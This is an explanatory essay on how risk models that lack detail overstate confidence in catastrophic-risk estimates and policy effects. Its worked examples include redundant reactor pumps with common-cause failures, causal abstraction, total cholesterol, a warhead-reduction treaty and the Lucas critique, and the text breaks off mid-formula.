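# Overconfidence from coarse models of catastrophic risk, and how to tell when a model lacks detail

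## What a risk model is and how much detail it can hold

A risk model is an explicit description, usually with probabilities, of how a harm could happen and how large it would be. Engineers use risk models to decide how many backup systems a nuclear reactor needs, insurers use them to price hurricane cover, and governments consult them before building flood defences or closing schools in an epidemic. People rely more on models for the rarest and largest harms, because there are few or no past events to count. No model includes everything, so its builder has to choose which causes, actors, places and times to represent separately, which to merge, and which to leave out.

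Those choices affect the estimated size of the risk, and they can also make a safeguard, rule or treaty look more effective, or more certain to succeed, than it is. Overconfidence means stating an estimate with more certainty than the evidence supports, and one cause is a model that lacks detail. The obvious remedy is to add detail, but every added part needs numbers, and data on catastrophes are scarce. A model full of guessed inputs can become more precise without becoming more accurate. The practical problem is therefore to tell whether a model has enough detail for the decision someone wants to base on it.

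### The common forms

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modeling into two parts. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard (a source of harm) to the harm itself. Risk estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They consider neither part sufficient, because estimates miss much of the risk without scenarios to work from, and analysts need estimates to settle a trade-off. Several standard methods combine the two.

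A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, according to *Fault Tree Analysis*, an article from the engineering association IEEE. The tree joins causes through logical gates. Suppose a reactor loses its backup cooling only if pump A and pump B both fail (an AND gate), and each pump fails if its motor breaks or its valve sticks (an OR gate). With a 0.6% chance of a broken motor and a 0.4% chance of a stuck valve, each pump fails just under 1% of the time. The analyst then combines the two pumps' probabilities to estimate the chance of losing backup cooling.

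An event tree runs the other way, from a starting event through the safeguards that might stop it. Suppose a fire breaks out in a warehouse once in ten years. The alarm fails in one fire out of ten, and in one out of twenty of those cases the sprinklers fail as well. Multiplying along the branch gives an uncontrolled fire about once in 2,000 years. Nuclear analysts use both kinds of tree together in a probabilistic risk assessment.

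A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows. Each event has a table that lists its probability for every combination of states of the events pointing to it. For example, a network might have arrows from a storm to each of two levees. The storm comes in 10% of years, and each levee fails with probability 20% in a storm year and 1% in a calm year. Each levee therefore fails in 2.9% of years. But if one fails, the chance that the other fails in the same year rises to about 14%, because the first failure is evidence of a storm.

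Simulations of many agents replace the diagram with a population. A programmer might create 10,000 artificial people, assign them to households, schools and workplaces, and let each infected person pass a disease to some of the people they meet. The programmer can then run the simulation a thousand times with schools open and a thousand times with schools closed, and compare the outcomes.

The simplest risk model is a single yearly hazard rate. If a catastrophe has a constant 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. This model can't estimate how much a treaty would reduce the risk, so the user has to assume an effect. If they assume that the treaty halves the yearly rate, the century's risk falls to 4.9%, but the calculation provides no way to check whether that assumption is realistic.

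Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research written for forecasters and effective altruists, complains that these communities tend to treat catastrophes as "cosmic dice-rolls" that strike an undifferentiated humanity. Disaster researchers usually split a risk into the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, their capacity to cope, and the response. A policy could act on any of these, but a single rate merges them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does accept constant rates as a standard way to represent individual failures and starting events inside a reactor model, though it warns that they may not suit every situation. Those rates are inputs to a much larger model, whereas the century calculation uses only a single rate.

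### Boundary, level of detail and faithfulness

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) distinguishes two decisions about a model. The external boundary sets what the model includes, and the limit of resolution sets the size of its smallest parts. In the handbook's example of a desk telephone, the analyst can draw the boundary close around the instrument if the complaint is that the bell is too quiet, but has to draw it much further out if the complaint is static on the line. In either case, the analyst must also decide whether to stop at the handset, its screws or its molecules. The limit of resolution is more commonly called the level of detail, which is how finely a model divides the causes, actors, places and times that it includes.

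A coarse model merges or omits parts that a more detailed model of the same system would separate. Every model is coarse compared with some other. Vesely and colleagues acknowledge that once analysts have fixed the smallest parts, they assume no knowledge of any interaction below that level. They advise choosing this level by the goal of the analysis and by feasibility, and for calculating a failure probability they suggest going down to the components for which data are obtainable. That is sensible, but the goal can require more detail than the data allow, as when a proposed safeguard acts below the level at which data are available.

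A detailed model can still give a bad answer about a policy. A model is unfaithful if the parts it includes do not respond to a change as the real parts would. The school simulation could track every pupil by name and address and still keep them all at home when the schools close, while real children go to their grandparents or to the shopping centre. It would then overstate the benefit of closing schools.

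### Two pumps and a shared cause

Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps. Either can cool the core, and each fails 1% of the times it is needed. The baseline risk, meaning the risk if nobody intervenes, is the chance that both fail together. The plant's owner is considering buying a third pump or moving the two existing pumps into separate rooms. The policy effect of each intervention is how much it would change the risk.

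The coarse model treats the failures as independent, so the probability that both pumps fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Adding a third pump multiplies the probability that all of them fail by another 0.01, which cuts it by 99%.

Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables every pump at once, such as a flooded pump room or a maintenance error repeated on each machine. Engineers call these common-cause failures. Write *p* for the chance that a pump fails and *β* for the shared portion. The chance that all of *n* pumps fail is then approximately

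*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.05, the shared term for two pumps is 5 in 10,000 and the independent term is about 0.9 in 10,000, for a total risk of about 5.9 in 10,000. Adding a third pump almost eliminates the independent term but doesn't change the shared term, so the risk falls only to about 5.0 in 10,000. Separating the two pumps reduces the shared term instead. If separation halves *β* to 0.025 and each pump still fails 1% of the time overall, the risk falls to about 3.45 in 10,000.

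| Chance that every pump fails, per 10,000 | Coarse model: failures independent | Detailed model: 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps | 1.00 | 5.90 |
| Third pump added | 0.01 (cut of 99%) | 5.01 (cut of 15%) |
| Two pumps, separated | 1.00 (no cut) | 3.45 (cut of 42%) |

If the detailed model is right, the coarse one is wrong about the baseline risk by a factor of nearly six. It also overstates the proportional benefit of the third pump and puts the benefit of separation at zero. It therefore ranks the third pump above separation, although separation would reduce the risk more.

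These are different errors, and correcting one need not correct the others. If the owner compares the coarse model with a long record of pump failures, finds the prediction too low, and multiplies it by 5.9, the baseline will be right. But the third pump will still appear to remove 99% of the risk, and separation will still appear worthless, because the correction does not change the model's structure. A coarse model can also rank options correctly when its baseline is wrong. For example, both models would give a lower risk for a pair of pumps that fail half as often as these, with the same shared portion of failures.

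Some decisions are the same whether they rest on the coarse model or the detailed one. The third pump lowers the risk by 0.99 in 10,000 in the coarse model and by 0.89 in 10,000 in the detailed one. An owner who asks only whether that reduction is worth the price of a pump will get the same answer from either, except in a very close case. Vesely and colleagues warn that a gross error in the model will produce a gross error in the decision, which is too strong as a general rule. But the coarse model does mislead someone who compares the pump with separation, or who announces that the plant is now a hundred times safer.

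The 5% is somewhat high but of the right order of magnitude. Ma and Kvarfordt (2021), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, estimate shared failures from the operating records of US reactors. For a pair of redundant components of any type, they put the chance that a failure disables both at about 2% on data from 1997 to 2015, down from 4% on data from 1991 to 2005. For failures to start in the motor-driven pumps that feed a reactor's steam generators in an emergency, the figure is 3.65%.

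Their figures also show that the detailed model lacked detail. It assumed that a shared cause always disables every pump, but such a cause often leaves one working. In a group of three components, a shared cause disables all three in only about 0.5% of failures. With 2% and 0.5% in the example, two pumps fail together about 3 times in 10,000 and three fail together about 0.5 times in 10,000, so the third pump cuts the risk by roughly 80%. If separation again halves the shared portion, it cuts the risk by about a third. The first refinement reversed the coarse model's ranking, and the second restored it by putting the third pump first again, although separation has a real value that the coarse model left out.

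### Three kinds of uncertainty

The NRC's 2017 revision of its guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk assessments divides uncertainty into three kinds. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers analysts put into the model, such as whether a pump fails 1% of the time or 2%. Model uncertainty arises when analysts could represent some aspect of the plant in several ways and none is clearly more correct. The agency's examples include how a coolant pump's seals behave after a loss of cooling. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about causes or scenarios that the model does not contain. Analysts know about some of these omissions, such as the lack of an earthquake model for a plant, but have not yet recognised others.

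Statisticians use the term structural error, or discrepancy, for what can go wrong under the second heading. It is the gap between the truth and what a model would output if all its inputs were correct. In the pump example, with 5% of failures shared, the coarse model's structural error is 4.9 in 10,000, even though the failure rate of 1% is exactly right. The headings overlap. The missing shared cause could go under structure, because the analyst was wrong to multiply the probabilities, or under completeness, because the model omits the flooded room. The NRC itself concedes that the line between parameter and model uncertainty is open to argument.

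Analysts treat uncertainty about a model's parameters, structure and omissions very unequally. They have mature methods for parameters, in which they assign each input a probability distribution and carry the distributions through to the result. When they are unsure about structure, the NRC observes, they typically pick one approach and proceed. For known omissions, the NRC recommends a bounding calculation to show that the missing item could not matter much even on pessimistic assumptions. It leaves unknown omissions to safety margins and similar precautions outside the model.

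A stated range of uncertainty may therefore cover only the parameters. Suppose the owner of the two pumps admits that the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%. In the coarse model, the baseline risk then ranges from 0.25 to 4 in 10,000, which looks generous but excludes the detailed model's 5.9. The range for the third pump's effect is worse, because it runs only from a 98% to a 99.5% cut in risk, and so the policy looks almost certain to work even though the owner is unsure of the failure rate.

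Level of detail does not fit neatly into this scheme. The NRC's guidance separates it from model uncertainty, on the grounds that analysts could always add detail if they needed to. But participants at an NRC workshop on fires, earthquakes and other hazards recorded "level of detail uncertainty" as its own category, alongside the other three. The workshop's approach seems safer, because analysts can add the necessary detail only if someone notices that it is needed and the data exist.

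### Where the data run out

Often the data do not exist. The shared portion in the pump example is a single number that combines floods, design flaws and botched maintenance. Separate rooms help against only some of these, and the halving was an assumption. Replacing it with an estimate would require knowing why pumps fail together. *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Stockton, 2003) looks for those causes, and for possible preventive measures, in shared pump failures from 1980 to 2000.

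Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, estimate that when motor-driven pumps fail to start, about 1.1% of all failures disable both pumps in a pair. The figure is about 3.5% for failures with an environmental cause, such as heat, smoke or debris, 1.9% for those due to human error, and 1.5% for design failures. A model that splits failures by cause in this way can help estimate the effect of separating the pumps, which acts mainly on the environmental causes.

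But each split leaves fewer events in every group, and there were few to begin with. Across the US reactor fleet, analysts recorded 164 shared failures of all kinds in the five years from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. Only two of those 13 were complete failures of the whole group. As safety has improved, there has been less data for the models. The records can hardly support splitting by both cause and component type, so to get usable estimates by cause, the researchers had to pool dissimilar components and different ways of failing. They judge these estimates more uncertain than those split by component type, which they would prefer to use in the next update of the reactor models.

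Such a choice can change the estimated benefit of a safeguard. Some reactors have emergency pumps of different designs, one driven by an electric motor and another by steam, so that a single fault is less likely to stop both. Some of the regulator's models include a shared failure of parts that both designs use, which lowers the estimated benefit of having diverse pumps. Such a failure occurred at one plant in 1998, when the packing failed in both types of pump. But NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* recommends against modelling it explicitly, because with so few events the addition would probably bring more uncertainty than benefit. The document acknowledges that leaving the failure out may understate the risk, and says analysts should treat that possibility as an uncertainty in their evaluation.

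## When a simplified model still predicts what a policy will do

A model can safely leave out a detail if it still predicts the policy's effect correctly. An engineer heating a sealed tank of gas can predict the pressure from the temperature alone, without tracking individual molecules. Doctors who tried to predict heart disease from total cholesterol, however, got contradictory results because the total combines two substances that act differently. Researchers who study causal models have found a formal condition that distinguishes these two cases.

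### Interventions in a causal model

The condition applies to structural causal models, which have variables, an equation that gives each variable's value from the others, and random inputs from outside the model. To represent an intervention, the analyst sets each variable the policy changes to a fixed value, in place of its equation, and leaves the other equations unchanged.

The two levees from the earlier example face the same storms. In years when one has failed, the other's chance of failure is about 14% instead of 2.9%. If engineers demolish the first levee, the analyst replaces its equation with the value "failed" and leaves the storm's equation alone. Demolishing a levee doesn't change the chance of a storm, so the second levee's chance of failure stays at 2.9%.

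A structural causal model implies one probability distribution for the case in which nobody intervenes and another for each intervention. A coarse model may match the detailed one when nobody intervenes and still differ from it under every policy.

### The consistency condition

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) defines when a detailed model and a coarse one agree about the effects of interventions. The definition uses two maps. The first, τ, turns each state of the detailed model into a summary, for example by averaging. The second, ω, pairs each intervention in the detailed model with one in the coarse model. The analyst also has to list the interventions that matter.

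There are then two ways to get a coarse prediction. The analyst can intervene in the detailed model and summarise the result, or translate the intervention first and carry it out in the coarse model. The models are consistent if both routes lead to the same probability distribution, for every intervention on the list:

τ(*P*(do *i*)) = *Q*(do ω(*i*)) for every listed intervention *i*

Here *P*(do *i*) is the distribution over detailed states after intervention *i*, and *Q*(do ω(*i*)) is the distribution over summaries after the matching coarse intervention. Applying τ to a distribution means summarising each detailed state and adding up the probabilities of states that share a summary.

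An invented example shows the two routes. Three reservoirs release water into a river system with two towns, and each cubic metre per second released raises the water by these amounts:

| Reservoir | Rise in town 1 (cm) | Rise in town 2 (cm) | Both towns added (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The coarse model includes only the average release and the average rise, and it predicts 1.2 cm of average rise for each cubic metre per second of average release. Suppose the operators release 10, 20 and 30 cubic metres per second from A, B and C. In the detailed model, the water rises by 31 cm in town 1 and 17 cm in town 2, an average of 24 cm. The average release is 20 cubic metres per second, so the coarse model also predicts an average rise of 20 × 1.2 = 24 cm. The two models would predict the same average rise for any other combination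 of releases.

The average release predicts the average water level because every reservoir adds the same total per unit released, even though the reservoirs affect individual towns very differently. Rubenstein and colleagues proved this for linear models. If each of *n* causes adds the same total *a* across *m* effects, then the average effect changes by *an*/*m* for every unit of the average cause, or 0.8 × 3/2 = 1.2 in this example. If reservoir C added only 0.4 cm in total, the average release would no longer be enough to predict the average level. Releasing 60 cubic metres per second from A alone would raise the average level by 24 cm, while releasing the same amount from C alone would raise it by 12 cm, although the average release is 20 in both cases.

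Even a consistent model is reliable only for the outcomes in its summary. If town 1 has a wall that holds back a rise of up to 30 cm, the releases described above still flood the town, but the average rise of 24 cm, though correct, does not reveal the flood.

Rubenstein and colleagues add two requirements for the map between interventions. Every coarse intervention must have at least one detailed counterpart, so that every policy in the coarse model is one that someone could carry out. The map must also preserve order, which means that if one detailed intervention consists of another plus an extra step, the same must hold for their coarse versions. They show with a small example that, without this rule, leaving the detailed system alone could correspond to taking action in the coarse model.

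### What a model can leave out

Analysts can also drop some variables. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a model stays consistent with the original after losing a variable that affects nothing else in it. They prove the same for a variable that no intervention under consideration changes, provided the model has no feedback loops. But if the missing variable influenced several others, the smaller model has to keep the correlation between them. For example, a model of two reactor pumps can omit the flood that disables both, as long as it records how often they fail together and none of the proposed policies affects flooding.

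Whether a model has enough detail therefore depends on which interventions are considered. Rubenstein and colleagues note that, in each of their examples, considering more interventions would break the consistency between the simplified and detailed models.

A short list of interventions is too easy to satisfy. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes two unrelated models, each with a single possible outcome. If the only intervention listed is to do nothing, each model counts as a consistent version of the other. Similarly, an analyst who has checked a coarse model only against existing conditions has tested it only for the case where no new policy is introduced.

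Allowing any intervention in one model to be paired with any intervention in another also causes trouble. Suppose, to adapt another of their examples, that a fire alarm switches on the sprinklers in one model but is not connected to them in a second. Someone could pair "sound the alarm" in the first model with "sound the alarm and switch on the sprinklers" in the second. The results would always match, even though the alarm controls the sprinklers in only one of the models.

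Beckers and Halpern close these gaps with a series of stricter definitions:

- In a *uniform transformation*, the two routes must agree whatever probabilities the analyst assigns to the outside conditions, so a match that depends on conveniently chosen probabilities no longer counts.
- In an *abstraction*, the way the coarse model summarises states also fixes which interventions correspond. Sounding the alarm has to correspond to sounding the alarm.
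- A *strong abstraction* must give a meaning to every intervention that someone could make in the coarse model.
- A *constructive abstraction* also sorts the detailed variables into separate groups and turns each group into one coarse variable.

Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction, which replaces each group of detailed variables with a single variable, to be the most useful kind in practice. Their example has 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the members of each group respond in the same way to two campaign advertisements. A model with only the three group totals can predict what the advertisements will do. It cannot represent a campaigner persuading one particular voter, because no intervention on the totals corresponds to that.

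### Two kinds of cholesterol

Total cholesterol fails the condition. In the history Rubenstein and colleagues recount, researchers assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol. Some trials found that a higher total reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. The total is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. The paper cites the American Heart Association for the view that LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. Diets that raise the total by the same amount can therefore have opposite effects on heart disease.

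Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, put hypothetical numbers on the problem. Each kind of cholesterol is either low or high, and the total is medium when exactly one of them is high. The chance of heart disease is:

| | LDL low | LDL high |
|---|---|---|
| **HDL low** | 40% (total low) | 80% (total medium) |
| **HDL high** | 10% (total medium) | 30% (total high) |

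A doctor who brings a patient's total to medium could leave them with a 10% or an 80% risk of heart disease, depending on the treatment. The average risk in this population is 48%, so the same instruction could help or harm. In the population's records, 61% of people whose total is already medium have heart disease, because nearly three quarters of them have the harmful mix. That figure is correct for those people, but it doesn't predict the result of either treatment.

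*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) states that two detailed values may share one coarse value only if they have the same effects. Total cholesterol breaks this rule, which the paper calls the abstract invariance condition.

A randomised trial, the usual remedy for misleading records, would not expose the problem either. A trial of a drug that raises HDL would find a risk of 10%, a trial of a drug that raises LDL would find 80%, and nothing in either trial would show that the answer depended on the drug. Spirtes and Scheines say an analyst asked about the effect of a medium total can give the whole range, assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching that total, or answer "can't tell". They consider it misleading to give one figure without a warning that others are possible, and either trial would produce one figure with no such warning.

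They also describe a case where the total is good enough. If a low, medium or high total means a 10%, 30% or 80% risk of heart disease, respectively, whatever the mix of the two components, the doctor can ignore the mix. But the total still can't predict how a treatment would affect another disease in their example, which depends on HDL alone.

### A treaty that cuts 200 warheads

The same can happen with a catastrophic risk. In an invented example, a country keeps nuclear warheads in silos and on submarines. Its yearly risk of an accidental launch rises by 4 units for every 100 silo warheads, because its leaders fear losing them in a surprise attack and may launch on a false alarm. The risk falls by 1 unit for every 100 submarine warheads, because these would survive an attack, giving the leaders time to check whether an alarm is real.

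A coarse model includes only the total number of warheads. Suppose the country has always kept 60% of them in silos and the rest on submarines. Every 100 warheads have added 2.4 units of risk through the silos and removed 0.4 through the submarines, so a model that adds 2 units of risk per 100 warheads fits the country's whole history perfectly. It predicts that a treaty to cut 200 warheads will lower the risk by 4 units.

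| Warheads removed | Change in risk, detailed model | Change in risk, coarse model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 from silos, 80 from submarines | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 200 from silos | −8 | −4 | 4 |
| 200 from submarines | +2 | −4 | 6 |

The treaty could lower the risk by 8 units or raise it by 2. It raises the risk if fewer than 40 of the 200 warheads come from silos. More years of data would not have revealed this, because the mix of warheads never changed.

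The analyst could repair the model by counting the two types separately. Or the negotiators could change the treaty to require the country to keep its usual 60% in silos, and the coarse model would then predict the effect exactly. A vaguely worded policy needs a more detailed model than a precisely worded policy does, because the model has to cover every way someone might carry the policy out.

### How large the error is

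Few simplified models satisfy the condition exactly, so it helps to measure how far they are from satisfying it. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) define the abstraction error as the largest gap between the results of the two routes over all interventions. In the treaty example, the error is 6 units. They let the user choose how to measure the gap, since one user may care about an outcome that another can ignore.

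A simplified model's largest error can come from an absurd way of carrying out an intervention. Someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but an ordinary heater with a fan will not do this. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer a second measure, which assigns a probability to each way of carrying out a coarse intervention and averages the error over those ways. The measure is the largest such average across all coarse interventions. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* similarly treats a coarse intervention as a random draw from the detailed ones.

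*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) uses abstraction error to fit simple epidemic models to a detailed simulation, and also averages that error over interventions. Policymakers usually favour some interventions, for example because of their cost, and the average can give those more weight. The paper warns that a low average may hide a large error for one particular intervention.

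In the treaty example, the average error can be much smaller than the maximum. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the country cuts in its usual proportions, a 5% chance that it cuts only silo warheads, and a 5% chance that it cuts only submarine warheads. The average error is then 0.05 × 4 + 0.05 × 6 = 0.5 units, a twelfth of the maximum error of 6 units.

A low average error limits how often large errors can occur. Dyer and colleagues rely on Markov's inequality: the probability of an error of at least *ε* is at most the average error divided by *ε*. With an average error of 0.5 units, the probability of an error of 5 units or more is at most 10%, and in this example it is 5%.

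The average error may satisfy someone who makes many small decisions, because their errors will roughly follow it. It is less useful to a country that signs one treaty. The average also depends on guesses about how the country will carry out the policy, and if submarines are expensive to run, it may prefer to retire those. For catastrophic risks, the maximum error seems a better measure, provided the analyst first excludes ways of carrying out the policy that nobody would choose.

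### When people respond to the policy

Economists recognised this problem decades before anyone wrote down the consistency condition. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) praised the short-term forecasts of the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies, but argued that this success was no evidence that the models could predict the effect of a new policy. The equations in such a model summarise people's decisions, which depend on their expectations. A new policy changes those expectations, and therefore the equations. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

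One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending. In a theory of Milton Friedman's, people spend a fixed share *k* of the income they expect in the long run, and temporary gains and losses barely affect them. A statistician who observes only current income, which mixes the two, will find that each extra dollar of income goes with extra spending of

*k* × *V* / (*V* + *T*)

where *V* is the variance of long-run income and *T* the variance of temporary income. If *k* is 0.9 and the variances are equal, the result is 45 cents.

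Suppose the government gives everyone a tax cut of $100 a year. If people believe it is permanent, they will spend $90 of it each year, and if they expect it to end after one year, they will spend very little. The fitted equation predicts $45 in both cases, because current income combines two components with different effects, just as total cholesterol does. A policy can also change the fitted figure. If the government made incomes steadier, *T* would shrink, and the figure would rise from 45 cents towards 90.

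The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Models built on it implied that a government could keep unemployment down for good by accepting permanently higher inflation. But once people expect the higher inflation, they allow for it when they set wages and prices, and unemployment rises again.

The models' equations stayed fixed when real people would have changed their behaviour. That makes a model unfaithful at any level of detail, so more equations of the same kind would not have helped. Lucas dismissed complaints that the models were too big or too simple as casual criticism. In the terms of the consistency condition, the models had left out people's expectations, a variable that the listed policies change.

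A fitted relation can mislead about a policy even when nobody reacts to it. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf, 2018) analyses a system in which one quantity affects another over time. Suppose that a plant's maintenance spending varies from month to month, with half of any deviation from normal carrying over to the next month. Each extra unit of spending improves the condition of the equipment by one unit the following month, and half of any change in condition also carries over to the next month. The paper's formulas then give a fitted slope of 0.67 between this month's spending and this month's condition. But if the plant permanently raised its spending by one unit, the equipment would eventually improve by 2 units, three times as much as the slope suggests.

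The fitted relation describes months when spending happened to be high, often after ordinary months, but the policy keeps spending high every month. As a result, the simple model understates the policy's benefit here. Janzing and colleagues restore consistency by instead summarizing past spending as a weighted sum in which recent months count for more.

### When there is no detailed model to compare with

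The consistency condition compares a simplified model with a detailed one, so checking it requires a detailed model. Dyer and colleagues have an epidemic simulation that they can run under any policy, and they want a simpler model because the simulation is slow and hard to interpret. But nobody has a trusted simulation of how nuclear wars begin. Without a trusted simulation, an analyst can't calculate the abstraction error, or can calculate it only against another uncertain model.

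Two models can also agree with each other and both be wrong about the world. A coarse model that perfectly matched the unfaithful school simulation would also overstate the benefit of closing schools. Rubenstein and colleagues concede that "There is no such thing as a 'correct' model". *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case in which a model predicts interventions correctly, but an abstraction of it that meets one of the stricter definitions does not. The paper proposes specifying which real actions count as which interventions, because otherwise the meaning of each model depends on a more detailed one, without end.

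Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, doubt that the condition holds for many of the summary variables people discuss in real life. They think the effect of changing such a variable depends so heavily on how it is changed that even a weak consistency condition is hard to find. In one of their examples, a strict speed limit and better public transport both reduce traffic on a road, but the speed limit may push drivers onto other roads, while better public transport would not. Reducing traffic on that road therefore has no single effect on traffic elsewhere.

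Even the direction of cause and effect can depend on which action is taken. Their toy model could describe two cities. In the first, adding police patrols increases recorded crime. In the second, an increase in recorded crime leads the city to add patrols. An official who adds patrols in the first city will conclude that average patrols across the two cities affect average recorded crime. An official who changes how the second city records crime will conclude the reverse. Both are right about their own action, but the averages alone have no causal direction.

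Janzing and Garrido Mejia support their claim with examples like these and do not survey how often real models fail. A model that fails the exact condition can also still be a good approximation, for instance if the speed limit diverts only a few drivers. But their objection is hard to avoid for broad quantities such as gross national product, which a government can change in many ways. They propose starting from a set of basic actions and defining cause and effect relative to them. Policy analysts can often do this, since a treaty or regulation can specify the actions it requires.

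Showing that a coarse model fails takes much less knowledge than showing that it is adequate. An analyst can reject the warhead model with just two ways of making the same cut and good reason to think they would change the risk differently. Defending the model means arguing that every likely way of making the cut would have about the same effect, which takes much of the knowledge that a detailed model would contain.

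## How missing detail makes a policy look more certain than it is

Even without a detailed model for comparison, an analyst can work out which way some common omissions push an estimate. A model may leave out the chance that its reasoning is wrong, the links between failures, people's reactions to the policy, or the uncertainty about each number in a long calculation. Choosing the policy with the best estimate adds another bias. Each of these can also make a policy look worse than it is, so an analyst can't tell which way to correct a model just from knowing that it is coarse.

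### A flaw in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument. Either the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway, or the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. Adding the probabilities of the two cases gives

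*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

where *P*(*X* | *A*) means the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The report supplies only this number. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

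One in a thousand is not an overly pessimistic guess for the rate of flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. They also describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7.

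The chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is. A flaw removes one reason for thinking the catastrophe unlikely, but other reasons may remain. In one of their examples, a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the analysis relied on the Earth's survival as evidence, although nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, under one in a trillion per year.

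Some critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since no argument can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. This reply is less helpful for a new technology when someone has proposed a far-fetched but not absurd way it could cause a catastrophe, because the two risks no longer obviously balance. Ord and colleagues also point out that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million.

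The formula extends from a risk to a policy effect. If the same argument covers the world with the policy and the world without it, subtracting one risk from the other gives

policy effect = (effect if sound) × *P*(*A*) + (effect if flawed) × *P*(not *A*)

Suppose a laboratory has a 1% yearly chance of releasing a dangerous virus, and a model predicts that a new containment system will lower this to one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the model's reasoning is flawed, in which case the system only halves the risk. The remaining risk is 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.005, or about 1 in 4,000, which is 250 times the model's figure. The system still cuts the risk by 97.5%, rather than the predicted 99.99%, so it is almost as worthwhile as the model implied. The error would do harm if the laboratory treated the problem as solved and dropped its other precautions.

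Doubt about the argument behind an estimate moves very high and very low estimates towards the middle. If a model predicts that a policy will have almost no effect, the possibility of a flaw raises the expected effect. Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of a flaw makes hardly any difference to a risk of around 10%.

### Safeguards that fail together

In the earlier example of two reactor pumps, shared causes limited how much a third pump could reduce the risk. More generally, if each safeguard fails with probability *p*, and a fraction *β* of those failures disables all of them, the chance that they all fail is at least *βp*, however many there are.

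Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques for making an AI system safe, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they fail together one time in ten. The true figure is probably in between, but even a little dependence raises the risk a lot. If just 5% of each technique's failures are shared by all ten, they fail together about 0.5% of the time, which is 50 million times the independent figure. With only three techniques, the chance is already down to 0.6%, and adding the other seven lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a model that assumes independence, each of those seven would cut the remaining risk by 90%.

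Dung and Mai conclude that a technique that fails in different conditions from the others can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions. They compared seven real techniques and tentatively found that many of the weaknesses overlap, though they based this on reasoning about the techniques and did not measure failures.

Measuring how often pairs of safeguards fail together may not show how often all of them do. Suppose three alarms each fail half the time, and the third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both work. Any two of the alarms look independent, which suggests that all three fail together one time in eight, but they do so one time in four. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a similar gap for 67 AI models. On open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, all the models were wrong together 2.5 to 8.3 times as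 often as estimates based on pairs suggested.

Dependence also weakens second opinions. An analyst might ask many experts for an estimate and take their agreement as confirmation. But if the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, then *N* estimates are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

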